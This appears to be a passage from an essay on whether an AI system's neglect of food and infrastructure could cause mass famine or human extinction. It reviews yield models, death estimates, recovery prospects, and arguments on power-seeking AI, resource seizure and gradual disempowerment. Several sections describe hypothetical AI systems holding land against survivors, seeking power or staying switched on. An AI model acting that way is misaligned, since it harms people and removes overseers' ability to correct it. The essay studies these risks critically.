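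In the first year, farmers ration the fertilizer, pesticides and fuel they have stored, and yields fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks are gone, yields are 35 to 48 percent lower than today. The losses reach about 75 percent in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, while most African countries lose much less because their farmers already use few of these inputs. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021) used an earlier version of the model and found similar losses of 10 to 30 percent in the first year and 34 to 43 percent later.

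The world now grows about 3,000 million tonnes of cereals a year. A loss of 35 to 48 percent would leave between 1,560 and 1,950 million tonnes, and 1,818 million would be enough to feed everyone on Earth. So even without industry, the fields might produce roughly enough grain to keep everyone alive, as long as people ate nearly all of it themselves, including the large share that now goes to animals and fuel.

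It also depends on farmers planting and harvesting the same land as before, because the model's losses are per hectare. That would be very hard without machines. Iowa has about 9 million hectares of maize and soybeans and 3.2 million people, which is almost 3 hectares per resident, counting children. A hard-working adult with a hoe can seldom manage more than one. Most of Iowa's fields would probably go unplanted unless millions of people moved there or somebody kept enough fuel for the tractors.

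Another weakness is that the model learns from places where farmers have always used few inputs. A farmer in Malawi plants varieties that suit poor soil and knows how to weed by hand. A farmer in Iowa buys new hybrid maize seed every year, and seed saved from a hybrid crop yields considerably less. Losses in industrial regions could therefore be worse than the comparison suggests. The researchers themselves want better data on factors that the model leaves out, according to Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*

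### Feeding everyone anyway

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) were more hopeful in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*. They modelled the loss of farm output in the same kind of disaster and concluded that ways to make up for it without industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over.

People have many ways to get more food after such a failure. They can eat the grain they now give to pigs. They can plant potatoes, which give more calories per hectare than wheat, and beans, which take nitrogen from the air and leave some of it in the soil. They can dig up parks and pastures, spread manure and ash, and feed cattle on straw and grass. None of this requires a new invention, and people did most of it before 1900.

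The land could feed everyone several times over if people organized themselves well, but they might not. Somebody in Tokyo who has never grown a potato would need seed potatoes, a spade, a plot, instructions and enough food to last until the harvest, all within a few weeks of losing electricity. Still, if the methods could feed everyone three times over, people could grow only a third of the possible food and avoid famine, provided they shared it.

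Later research on *resilient foods*, meaning foods that people could still produce after a global disaster, deals mostly with the loss of sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Some of the options are industrial, such as turning wood into sugar or growing edible bacteria on natural gas. These would be very useful if crops failed, but only while factories still ran. Seaweed farming is simpler, and Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it could expand to provide the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food demand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war. Part of this would be animal feed and fuel, however, and people would have to make large amounts of rope for the farms.

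Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2019) studied the worst combination in *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*. They considered mushrooms grown on dead trees, calories extracted from leaves, cattle and rabbits fed on what was left over, fishing, and hardy crops in the tropics. They concluded that these foods could feed everyone with only a little preparation. Few governments have made even that preparation, and much of this research comes from one small group. Denkenberger co-founded the nonprofit ALLFED, whose *Catastrophic risks to food* gives the same upper figure for crop losses, 48 percent.

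### How many might die

The number of deaths depends above all on how much keeps working outside the failed system.

If one country's food system fails, the rest of the world can easily produce enough to feed it. A country of 50 million people could live on 11 million tonnes of grain a year, about 2 percent of the 504 million tonnes that FAO expects countries to trade in 2026/27. The deaths would come from delay, damaged ports and roads, or a government that refused help.

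North Korea in the 1990s is a useful precedent because its farms relied heavily on machines and fertilizer, and it lost most of its fuel and fertilizer when Soviet support ended. Floods then ruined several harvests. Demographers estimate that between about 240,000 and 1 million people died, or 1 to 5 percent of the population, even though the country received food aid. Cuba also lost its Soviet fuel and fertilizer then, and its people became thin but didn't starve in large numbers. In Ireland in the 1840s, potato blight and a grossly inadequate government response killed about 12 percent of the population. If the range across these three cases held for a country of 50 million, between very few people and 6 million would die.

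The outcome is much harder to estimate if the world's food logistics fail while farms keep working. Countries export only about 17 percent of the cereals they grow. If only ships stopped, importing countries could save many lives by slaughtering livestock and rationing bread, but if trucks and trains stopped too, every large city would soon be in danger.

Even so, keeping a city's people alive takes much less transport than supplying the city normally. Ten million people could live on 6,000 tonnes of grain a day, which is 300 truckloads of 20 tonnes. If each round trip took four days, 1,200 trucks would be enough. An army could probably deliver the grain if it had fuel, knew where the grain was and acted quickly. Deaths could range from a few million to well over a billion, depending mostly on how soon people improvised. No good estimate exists, and nobody has seen such a failure on even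 a tenth of that scale.

The loss of all industry would be worst, and there is no good estimate for that either. People often repeat the claim that a long blackout would kill up to 90 percent of Americans. The claim gained much of its authority from a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman took the figure from a novel and asked William Graham, the chairman of a commission on electromagnetic attacks, whether it was realistic. Graham thought it was in the right range, because the country could probably support about 30 million people as a basically rural economy. He was making a rough comparison with the past rather than modeling how people would die.

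A better method comes from research on nuclear winter, in which Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) calculated how many people the remaining food could support and counted everyone else as dead. The same method gives a rough estimate here. If yields fall as far as Moersdorf and colleagues expect and 15 percent of the grain is wasted, as it is now, the rest could feed 6.1 to 7.6 billion people living on cereals alone, leaving 0.7 to 2.2 billion without food. If people also fail to plant a third of the land, the number without food rises to between 3.3 and 4.3 billion.

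Other crops, fish and grazing animals would reduce these numbers, but unequal sharing would raise them, perhaps by a lot. People with spare grain rarely give all of it to distant strangers, and without trucks they couldn't deliver it. The calculation makes it fairly clear that a permanent loss of industry could kill billions of people, but that the land could still feed billions of others.

An AI system that neglected the power supply would probably not do this much damage, because a neglected grid wears out a piece at a time and most of its parts remain usable when people regain control. A solar storm can burn out many large transformers in a day, and factories need months or years to build new ones. The loss of all industry is better seen as an upper limit on what neglect alone could cause.

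### Whether anyone would be left

Even the worst of these numbers is far from extinction. If 99.9 percent of humanity died, 8.3 million people would remain, roughly as many as lived on Earth when farming began. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and conditions, so extinction would require survival and adaptation to fail everywhere.

Neglect is especially unlikely to kill everyone, because it harms only people who depend on the neglected service. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and drive off outsiders, so they would not starve if freight deliveries stopped. The world's many small farmers would lose fertilizer, phones and medicines, but most could keep growing their own food.

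Some whole countries would also do fairly well. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) compared island nations as possible refuges from disasters that block sunlight, and rated Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient. New Zealand produces far more food than its people can eat, and if only trade failed, it would have a surplus of milk and lamb. But it would soon run short of diesel, because its only oil refinery closed in 2022.

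In "Catastrophe, social collapse, and human extinction" (2008), the economist Robin Hanson was more worried than the facts about islands and farmers would suggest. He argued that modern societies are productive because people have slowly matched tools, skills, roads and institutions to one another. A disaster that destroys some of these can make the rest useless, just as a bakery's oven is useless without flour, so output falls by more than the direct damage.

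Hanson also pointed out that many kinds of disaster roughly follow a *power law*, in which severe events are rarer than mild ones but not as rare as people expect. For wars, he used figures in which the chance of more than *D* deaths falls in proportion to

*D*^(−0.41).

A war ten times as deadly is then only about 2.6 times less likely. Expected deaths are the number killed multiplied by the probability, so each tenfold step up in size adds about 3.9 times as many expected deaths as the step before, and so most of the expected harm comes from wars larger than any in history. This is a good reason to take extreme disasters seriously, but it assumes that a pattern found in wars that killed millions also holds for wars that might kill billions. Nobody has shown that famines caused by AI would follow the same pattern.

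Hanson argued that whether anyone survives the most extreme disasters depends on how much people differ in their resistance. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, a disaster only slightly stronger than one that killed 99 percent of people would kill the rest. If people differed greatly, some would survive even a much stronger disaster. He therefore suggested protected refuges, perhaps occupied by people who already live by foraging or simple farming.

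People differ enormously in how exposed they are to a failure of delegated services. An office worker in Singapore may depend on many automated systems, while a herder in northern Kenya depends on almost none. The gap would shrink if AI systems spread to every farm and village, but they would have to spread very far before the herder was as exposed as the office worker.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez examined the survivors' chances more closely in three disasters of increasing severity.

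- Half of humanity dies, and buildings, machines and the climate are unharmed.
- 90 percent die, leaving about 800 million, with damaged infrastructure and a severely disrupted climate.
- 99.99 percent die, leaving about 800,000, also with extensive damage and a disrupted climate.

She judged extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely in the first case and still fairly unlikely in the third. Survivors would be spread across many separate groups, all of which would have to fail for humanity to die out. They would also have time to learn, because at first they could live on the food everybody else had left behind.

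That last point doesn't apply well to a famine. A pandemic that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave the survivors with over a thousand tonnes of grain each, far more than they could eat before it rotted. In a famine, people eat the stores before they die, and they may also eat the seed, the breeding animals and the draught oxen. Survivors of a famine caused by neglect would therefore start with less food than Rodriguez's survivors. However, most of the dead would be people who had depended on the failed system, and the remaining farmers would know how to grow more food.

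The argument from separate groups is stronger. If 1,000 groups each had a 99 percent chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The weak point is the assumption of independence, which would fail if one cause reached every group, such as a new disease, a darkened sky, or an AI system still acting after the collapse.

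A group can be very small and still last. In 2005, Jody Hey estimated from genetic data that the population that first settled the Americas had an effective size of fewer than 80 people. Effective size is roughly the number of people who passed on their genes, so the whole group was larger, but still small. Several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians lived cut off from the rest of humanity for roughly 10,000 years, until British colonists arrived.

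### Violence, disease and abandoned reactors

Pitcairn Island, in the South Pacific, shows that a small group can survive and grow despite deadly violence among its members. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there with six Polynesian men, eleven women and a baby. When an American ship found them 18 years later, only one of the fifteen men was alive, and most of the others had been murdered. But the women and children had survived, and by 1856 nearly 200 people lived on the island, which had fertile soil and no neighbours to raid it.

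Farmers near a starving city would be less safe. Suppose a village has enough grain to feed its residents for a year, and refugees arrive who outnumber them two to one. If everyone shares, the grain will run out after four months. If they fight, the village may lose both its grain and the people who know how to plant the next crop. Violence can therefore kill people who would otherwise have survived, and it would be worst near cities and along roads.

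Refugees also carry disease. Most deaths in the Irish famine were from infections such as typhus and dysentery, because hunger had weakened people and crowds spread the germs. Without electricity, cities would lose clean water and sewage treatment, and nobody would make vaccines or antibiotics. Remote foragers who have never been exposed to measles could suffer terribly if outsiders fled to their forests. Still, people lived without antibiotics until the last century, and even very deadly infections have usually left some victims alive. A disease able to kill everyone would be a separate catastrophe, though a collapse would make it harder to stop.

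Hazardous sites need people to look after them. The world has more than 400 nuclear reactors, which keep producing heat after they shut down. If the grid fails, diesel generators run the cooling pumps, but sites often have only about a week's supply of diesel. When cooling fails, the nuclear fuel can melt, as it did at Fukushima in 2011, and the pools that hold used fuel can boil dry. Without maintenance, chemical plants could also leak and dams could burst.

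These accidents could make large areas dangerous without threatening the species. After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet government evacuated everyone from a zone that now covers about 2,600 square kilometres in Ukraine. More than a thousand people moved back, and some lived there for decades. A hundred such accidents at once would cause many cancers and ruin good farmland, mostly in rich countries in the northern hemisphere. Africa has one operating nuclear power station, and New Zealand has none. If the neglect were slow, operators would also have time to shut the reactors down and bring in fuel for the pumps.

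War is a more serious danger, because several of the states that might collapse have nuclear weapons. A government that can't feed its people might attack a neighbour that can, or lose control of its own weapons. ALLFED warns that a nuclear war could destroy up to about 90 percent of the world's food production, mainly because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. Subsistence farmers who could survive a failure of trucks and fertilizer would then lose their crops as well. This is probably the most plausible way for neglect to kill nearly everyone, but it would also require someone outside the food system to decide to use nuclear weapons.

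### What survivors could rebuild

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the survivors kept their farms, laws and universities, and wages rose because workers were scarce. This suggests that societies can withstand losses of that size. There is no precedent for losing 90 percent of people worldwide. The closest case is the Americas after 1492, where disease, war and enslavement killed perhaps 90 percent of the population in about 150 years. Many peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca states never returned, because conquerors had taken their land.

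Survivors of a modern collapse would have great advantages over the first farmers. They would inherit wheat, maize, potatoes, cattle and chickens that people took thousands of years to breed. Cities would contain more steel than they could use, and they would know that germs cause disease and that a magnet moving near a wire produces electricity. Libraries would preserve much more knowledge, as long as the buildings stayed dry and some survivors could read.

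Survivors would struggle because, as Hanson points out, skills and tools have to match each other. A chip factory is useless without its suppliers, so people would have to return to simpler technology, perhaps that of 1800, and work forward again. Coal could probably fuel this recovery, despite the common worry that earlier generations have already dug up what was easiest to reach. More than a trillion tonnes of known reserves remain, some of it in open mines near the surface, and Britain in 1850 dug only about 60 million tonnes a year.

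If 830,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, the population would take about 930 years to return to today's 8.3 billion. At 0.1 percent a year, which is closer to the pace of most of history, it would take more than 9,000 years, and another disaster could well happen in that time. Recovery wouldn't require nearly that many people, though. About a billion people lived on Earth in 1800, when steam engines were already in use, and the industrial revolution began in a country of fewer than 10 million.

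## Whether the catastrophe would be existential

A catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent, so a collapse from which humanity recovered would not qualify, even if rebuilding took 9,000 years. Sceptics can argue that neglect gives no reason to expect permanent loss. An AI system that leaves hill villages out of its delivery plan does not hunt down the people who leave with seed potatoes. Some of them would survive, learn to farm and teach their children, and their descendants would eventually build towns again.

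A comparison in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) supports this view. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system that sought power would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. Neglect is more like the contamination, because it could kill enormous numbers of people but wouldn't resist those who later tried to repair the damage.

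Anyone who expects the loss to be permanent therefore needs a further premise. The main candidates are these.

- *The system keeps what survivors need.* It goes on using the land, energy and machines after the famine, and people can never get them back.
- *People have already lost the power to decide.* No government, company or electorate can take decisions back from AI systems, and none ever will.
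- *Survivors can't rebuild.* Nobody stops them from trying, but the collapse has left some lasting obstacle that they can't overcome.

### If the system keeps the land

Suppose half the people in the food country have died, and the system still runs almond orchards with self-driving harvesters on land that survivors want for potatoes. If the system is merely neglectful, they can cut down the trees and plant potatoes. They lose the land permanently only if the system keeps them out year after year. The system is then competing with them for resources, and its neglect has become something close to a takeover, as in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about a system that guards its reward.

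An indifferent system could start such a contest without disliking people. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled this in 2015. The philosopher David Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that their model divides the world into regions, and a system moves resources between them to get the highest total score. If the score ignores a region, the system takes the region's resources whenever it can use them to score more elsewhere. If the region's state can change the score by at most *c*, the system still takes resources from it when the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

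For example, suppose that diverting a river away from the hills would add 8 units to the system's reward through almond exports, and that the worst possible outcome in the hills would subtract 5. The system would then get the most reward by diverting the river, even though its reward also depends on what happens to the people in the hills. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent system to leave people alone must show that the system wouldn't benefit overall from taking their resources.

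It may be easy to show that the system would leave scattered survivors alone. If a remote valley would yield 2 units of resources a year, and fencing and guarding it would use 6, the system has no reason to take it. For the loss to be permanent, the system would have to find it worthwhile to hold nearly all habitable land, or expect the survivors to threaten it later. A system that ran one country's food supply would also have to gain control of much that nobody had put in its charge.

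### The argument about power-seeking

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that set out to gain such control. In 2021 he gave a rough probability to each of its six premises about what will happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would bring them, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
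| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

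Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5 percent. When he tried low and high values, he got results from about 1 to 40 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent.

These figures aren't estimates of the risk from neglect, because Carlsmith explicitly leaves out catastrophes in which a misaligned system never seeks power. But a system that has to keep survivors out of the orchards must foresee that they will come and know how to stop them, so it needs much the same abilities as the systems in his argument. It would have one advantage over most of them, because people would already have given it control of the farms and trucks. Carlsmith notes that automated infrastructure is easier for such a system to control than infrastructure that needs human workers.

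He doesn't assume that the system would win. People might respond to frightening failures with global bans on some kinds of automation, much as they have avoided human cloning. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several related arguments, including one that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence. A freight scheduler could be fully autonomous and still lack the range of abilities needed to fight a war over farmland.

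Many writers expect capable systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that a useful thing is not always worth pursuing regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument requires a much stronger claim, that many kinds of intelligent system would pursue power to an extent that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad finds five weaknesses in theorems that people use to support this claim.

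- Many of them prove something else, for instance that a system tends to keep its options open.
- They treat the system as clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to describe with basic models of learning from reward.
- They assume almost nothing about the designers, who could give great weight to the region where people live.
- Some of the dangers they identify have fairly simple remedies, such as making the system ignore plans that people would probably judge catastrophic.
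- The systems in them lack moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI models can already reproduce many human moral judgements.

One of these theorems comes from a 2021 paper by Alex Turner and several colleagues. Suppose a system can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards are shuffled among the states at random, being switched off has the highest reward only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the system does better by staying on. The theorem generalizes this count. Turner later argued that reward need not become a system's goal.

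Thorstad responds by replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a set of 97 harmless states in which the system counts sheep and from which it can never return. The highest reward then lies in Dreamland 97 percent of the time, so by the same reasoning most systems would choose to go there. A sophisticated system might instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. But if it would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

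Thorstad's objections seriously weaken the claim that almost any capable system would seize power. They apply less to a system that already cares nothing for people. He accepts that such a system would treat people badly, and compares its indifference to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds each morning. In the neglect scenario, the faulty reward may produce that indifference, but it wouldn't give the system the ability to hold farmland against everyone who wants it. It also remains to be shown that a system trained on human writing would be indifferent enough to try.

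The contest for land might not require an AI that plans, because people could do the planning. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, served its users' strategy without having one of its own. The owners of the almond estates could likewise use automated cameras and drones to keep survivors out, while the food system only scheduled harvests. This could happen sooner than an AI takeover because it requires less capable AI.

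Neglect would then cause the famine, but misuse would prolong it. It is harder to see why the famine would last forever, since owners die and quarrel, and their heirs may want something else. Today's agents can already plan a simulated business for a year, so a future food system that can't plan seems less likely than it once did.

### If people have already lost the power to decide

People could also lose their future without any battle over farmland. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for this. Its six-step argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability or any attempt by AI systems to seize power.

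1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where an economy or state already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
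5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If enough goes wrong together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

The second step is the most original. Workers in the United States have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore mostly produce what people want without being ordered to. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to keep people alive and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people underestimate this protection because they have never lived without it.

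They compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. In the food country, the ministry might once have worried about hungry villages because it needed their taxes and soldiers. If almond exporters pay the taxes and drones guard the border, the ministry has less reason to listen when the villages complain.

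Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is booming. AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, or suppliers might stop maintaining services that only people use.

Suppose a family spends 30 percent of its income on food. Its income doubles, but competition for land makes food five times as expensive. Food now takes 75 percent of its income. If food prices then double, the family can't buy enough to eat. Virtual entertainment might be almost free by then, since it takes very little land.

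This neglect comes from the economy as a whole and doesn't require any one system to have a badly written reward. Every AI system could do what its owner asked while people collectively lost control.

A correction might not help for long, either. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. A country that restricts AI may fall behind countries that don't. Citizens have always had revolt as a last resort, but automated surveillance and policing could make that hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing all this, but they suggest partial measures, such as taxing income from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

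In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that people would gradually hand over control to AI in a way that led to their extinction, most likely with the process under way in the 2030s. He expected this to happen through a self-sufficient machine economy, much like the "production web" he had described with Russell. His estimate is a personal judgement and depends on very fast progress in automating physical work as well as office work.

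The sociological objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes things worse. Their account includes almost no serious opposition, although technological change has often provoked it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

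Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. If people expect AI to take away their influence, they may organize against it long before it does. The resulting conflict could itself be very destructive, so he doesn't conclude that the future is safe.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly across the whole world. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They think it is still possible to intervene, but they doubt that resistance would succeed once people had lost the money, jobs and military importance that make governments take them seriously. Opposition is therefore likely to be most useful early on.

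Another objection is that well-behaved AI systems could warn people. A citizen could ask an AI adviser whether the country was losing control of its food supply and what to do about it. This would help a great deal if people asked and acted on the answer. But an exporter's adviser might still tell the exporter how to win the next contract, and a government's adviser might refuse to help citizens bring the government down.

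A few people who own or direct the AI systems could instead keep power while everyone else loses it. This may well be more likely than everyone losing power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners can lose control too, and cite the English landowners who lost influence to industrialists during the industrial revolution. But those landowners lost influence to other people, so the example only partly supports the claim.

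Even a lasting loss of influence isn't always an existential catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three kinds of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems might exercise power over people, leave people unable to obtain what they value, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. A country could experience the third kind while everyone in it ate well and lived freely.

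*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without controlling AI directly. An airline passenger similarly chooses the destination and leaves the flying to the pilot. The comparison works only as long as people can switch to a different AI system, as passengers can change airlines.

Carlsmith sees a 5 percent chance that permanent disempowerment wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, partly because the AI systems might create a good future themselves. He also thinks it could turn out to be right for people to share power with AI, if they chose to and understood the choice.

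### If survivors can't rebuild

A collapse could be permanent even if every machine stopped and survivors were free to farm wherever they liked, because another disaster might strike before they recovered.

Suppose that in each century the survivors have a 1 percent chance of recovering and a 1 percent chance of dying out. They are then as likely to die out as to recover. If the chance of dying out is only 0.01 percent, the chance that they recover first is

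1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 99 percent.

The lower danger is more plausible for natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, mostly with stone tools. If the danger of extinction had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^3000, or about 1 in 12 trillion. Only a species that survived could make this calculation, so it may somewhat overstate how safe people have been. But a collapse could leave new dangers behind, such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

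Neglect alone would leave few such obstacles. It might exhaust soil, let machinery rust and leave seed stores empty, but it wouldn't use up the coal or block sunlight, and farmers somewhere would still have seed. The argument for permanent collapse is therefore weak unless a war follows the famine or the machines keep running. Whether the machines could keep running also matters for the other two arguments.

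### Whether the machines would outlast the people

An AI system that let its mechanics starve would eventually run out of working machines. Suppose one in five of the food system's working trucks and harvesters breaks down each year and nobody repairs them. After ten years, 11 percent still work, and after twenty, about 1 percent. The data centre that runs the system needs electricity, cooling and new chips, and it might fail much sooner. People who had survived elsewhere for those twenty years could then reclaim the farmland.

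Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about human societies. Until now, economies and states that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed, because they relied on those people. This reliance doesn't save people who die before the collapse, but it makes permanent neglect very difficult.

Automating most repairs wouldn't remove this protection. If robots can make every part of a harvester except one bearing, the harvesters will stop working when the spare bearings run out, even if the supply lasts ten years. To keep going indefinitely, the machines would need to mine the ore, make the steel, generate the power, build the chips and replace the robots that do all of this, without relying on people at any step. Today's mines, power stations and chip factories are far from being able to run without people.

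If machines could do the whole job, survivors could no longer wait for them to wear out. A fleet of 1,000 harvesters that loses 200 a year can last indefinitely if other machines build 200 replacements each year, and it would still be tending the orchards as well as ever two generations later. The system would also no longer need human workers. In the too-narrow-proxy model, that need was the last protection left when the reward omitted something essential.

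How long the system lasts also depends on how far ahead it plans. A system that optimizes only for this year's exports may neglect its own trucks along with the soil, and soon break down. One that plans decades ahead would maintain the trucks, and might store spare bearings before the last person who could make them died. Complete self-repair would make a permanent loss possible but not certain, because it would not make the system guard the orchards, and people could try to sabotage or reprogram the machines.

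### Multiplying the links

A simple estimate of the whole risk multiplies the probabilities of the five links. With invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a faulty reward is 50 percent, the chance of authority without a fallback is 20 percent, the chance that nobody corrects the neglect in time is 20 percent, the chance of mass death is 10 percent, and the chance that survivors never recover is 1 percent. The result is

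0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. That would be a small risk, though not a negligible one when the loss is humanity's whole future.

The calculation is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier links have occurred. People often estimate each link separately and then multiply, which can give a badly wrong answer when one cause affects several links. Total dependence on self-repairing AI is such a cause, because it would remove the fallback, make neglect harder to correct, increase the death toll and leave survivors less to rebuild with.

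Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the world becomes totally dependent in this way. The table gives each link one probability for that world and another for a less dependent one, keeping the link's average probability the same as before.

| Link | Average | Dependent world | Less dependent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Authority and no fallback | 20% | 100% | 11.1% |
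| No correction in time | 20% | 80% | 13.3% |
| Mass death | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| No recovery ever | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |
| All five together | 0.002% | 1% | 0.0002% |

The overall risk is now a tenth of 1 percent plus nine-tenths of 0.0002 percent, or about 1 in 1,000. The average for each link hasn't changed, but the risk is 50 times the first answer because the early links are also evidence about what kind of world it is. Someone who learned that the first three links had happened should think the world was about 86 percent likely to be dependent, which would make the chance of mass death 44 percent instead of 10 percent.

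Nearly all the risk in this example comes from the dependent world. If the chance of total dependence were 1 in 100, and the last two columns stayed the same, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks complete self-repair is very unlikely, or who expects people to keep a fallback, can therefore reasonably estimate a far smaller risk than a pessimist who agrees about everything else.

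Carlsmith warns about this error in his own argument, because people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. He also warns that adding premises can make the final estimate artificially low. If a cautious person gives every premise 50 percent, five premises yield 1 in 32 and ten yield 1 in 1,024, even if both sets describe the same events. To check his result, he reduced his argument to three premises and again got about 5 percent. He notes that this is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

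Sienicki and Sienicki add that the institutions that prevent a disaster may also help people recover from it. In the food country, for example, the dispatchers who could correct the neglect would also organize food deliveries after a collapse. Dismissing them would raise both *p*, the chance of a catastrophe, and 1 − *Q*, the chance that humanity then reaches an existential endpoint.

### Why a model may not settle the question

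Calculating these probabilities from a model would be better than inventing them, but Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) explain in *Extinction Risks from AI* why this may be extremely difficult. They consider the hypothesis, which they call *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. The name comes from the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They ask what a model would have to include to test one common argument for the hypothesis, without arguing for or against the hypothesis themselves.

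They compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If someone says the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the dispute, however good its mathematics. A model of extinction from AI would similarly have to meet several conditions.

- Human concerns such as being fed or being alive can't be ready-made labels in it, because one source of danger is the difficulty of defining them.
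- The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The system must have a realistic way around restrictions, for instance by acting through people, copying itself or doing something that its designers never foresaw.
- The model's makers must have tried to represent the real world with reasonable accuracy.

To prove anything with the model, experts must also be able to work out which strategies are close to optimal. Each of the other conditions makes this harder. The real world, for example, includes everything relevant, but nobody can work out which strategies are near-optimal in it.

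The model that divides a budget among exports, food and soil explains how a reward can crowd out food. It doesn't show whether a real system would starve a country, let alone end humanity. The model is simple enough that anyone can find the plan with the highest reward in a minute, but it treats food as a ready-made quantity, nobody in it can break into a silo, and the system can't behave unexpectedly. A simple model in which survivors always recover would be no better as evidence that the catastrophe wouldn't be existential.

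Experiments can't completely fill the gap either, because a realistic test of extinction would require building a dangerously powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. Their analysis covers a single powerful AI with the wrong goal, but they expect risks that arise from whole societies, which would include gradual disempowerment, to be just as hard to model.

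They do see some hope in dividing the question into smaller ones that researchers can study separately. The neglect scenario suits this approach fairly well, because some of its steps depend on facts that can be checked. For example, an engineer can measure how many days an automated warehouse runs before it needs a person, and list every part that its robots can't make.
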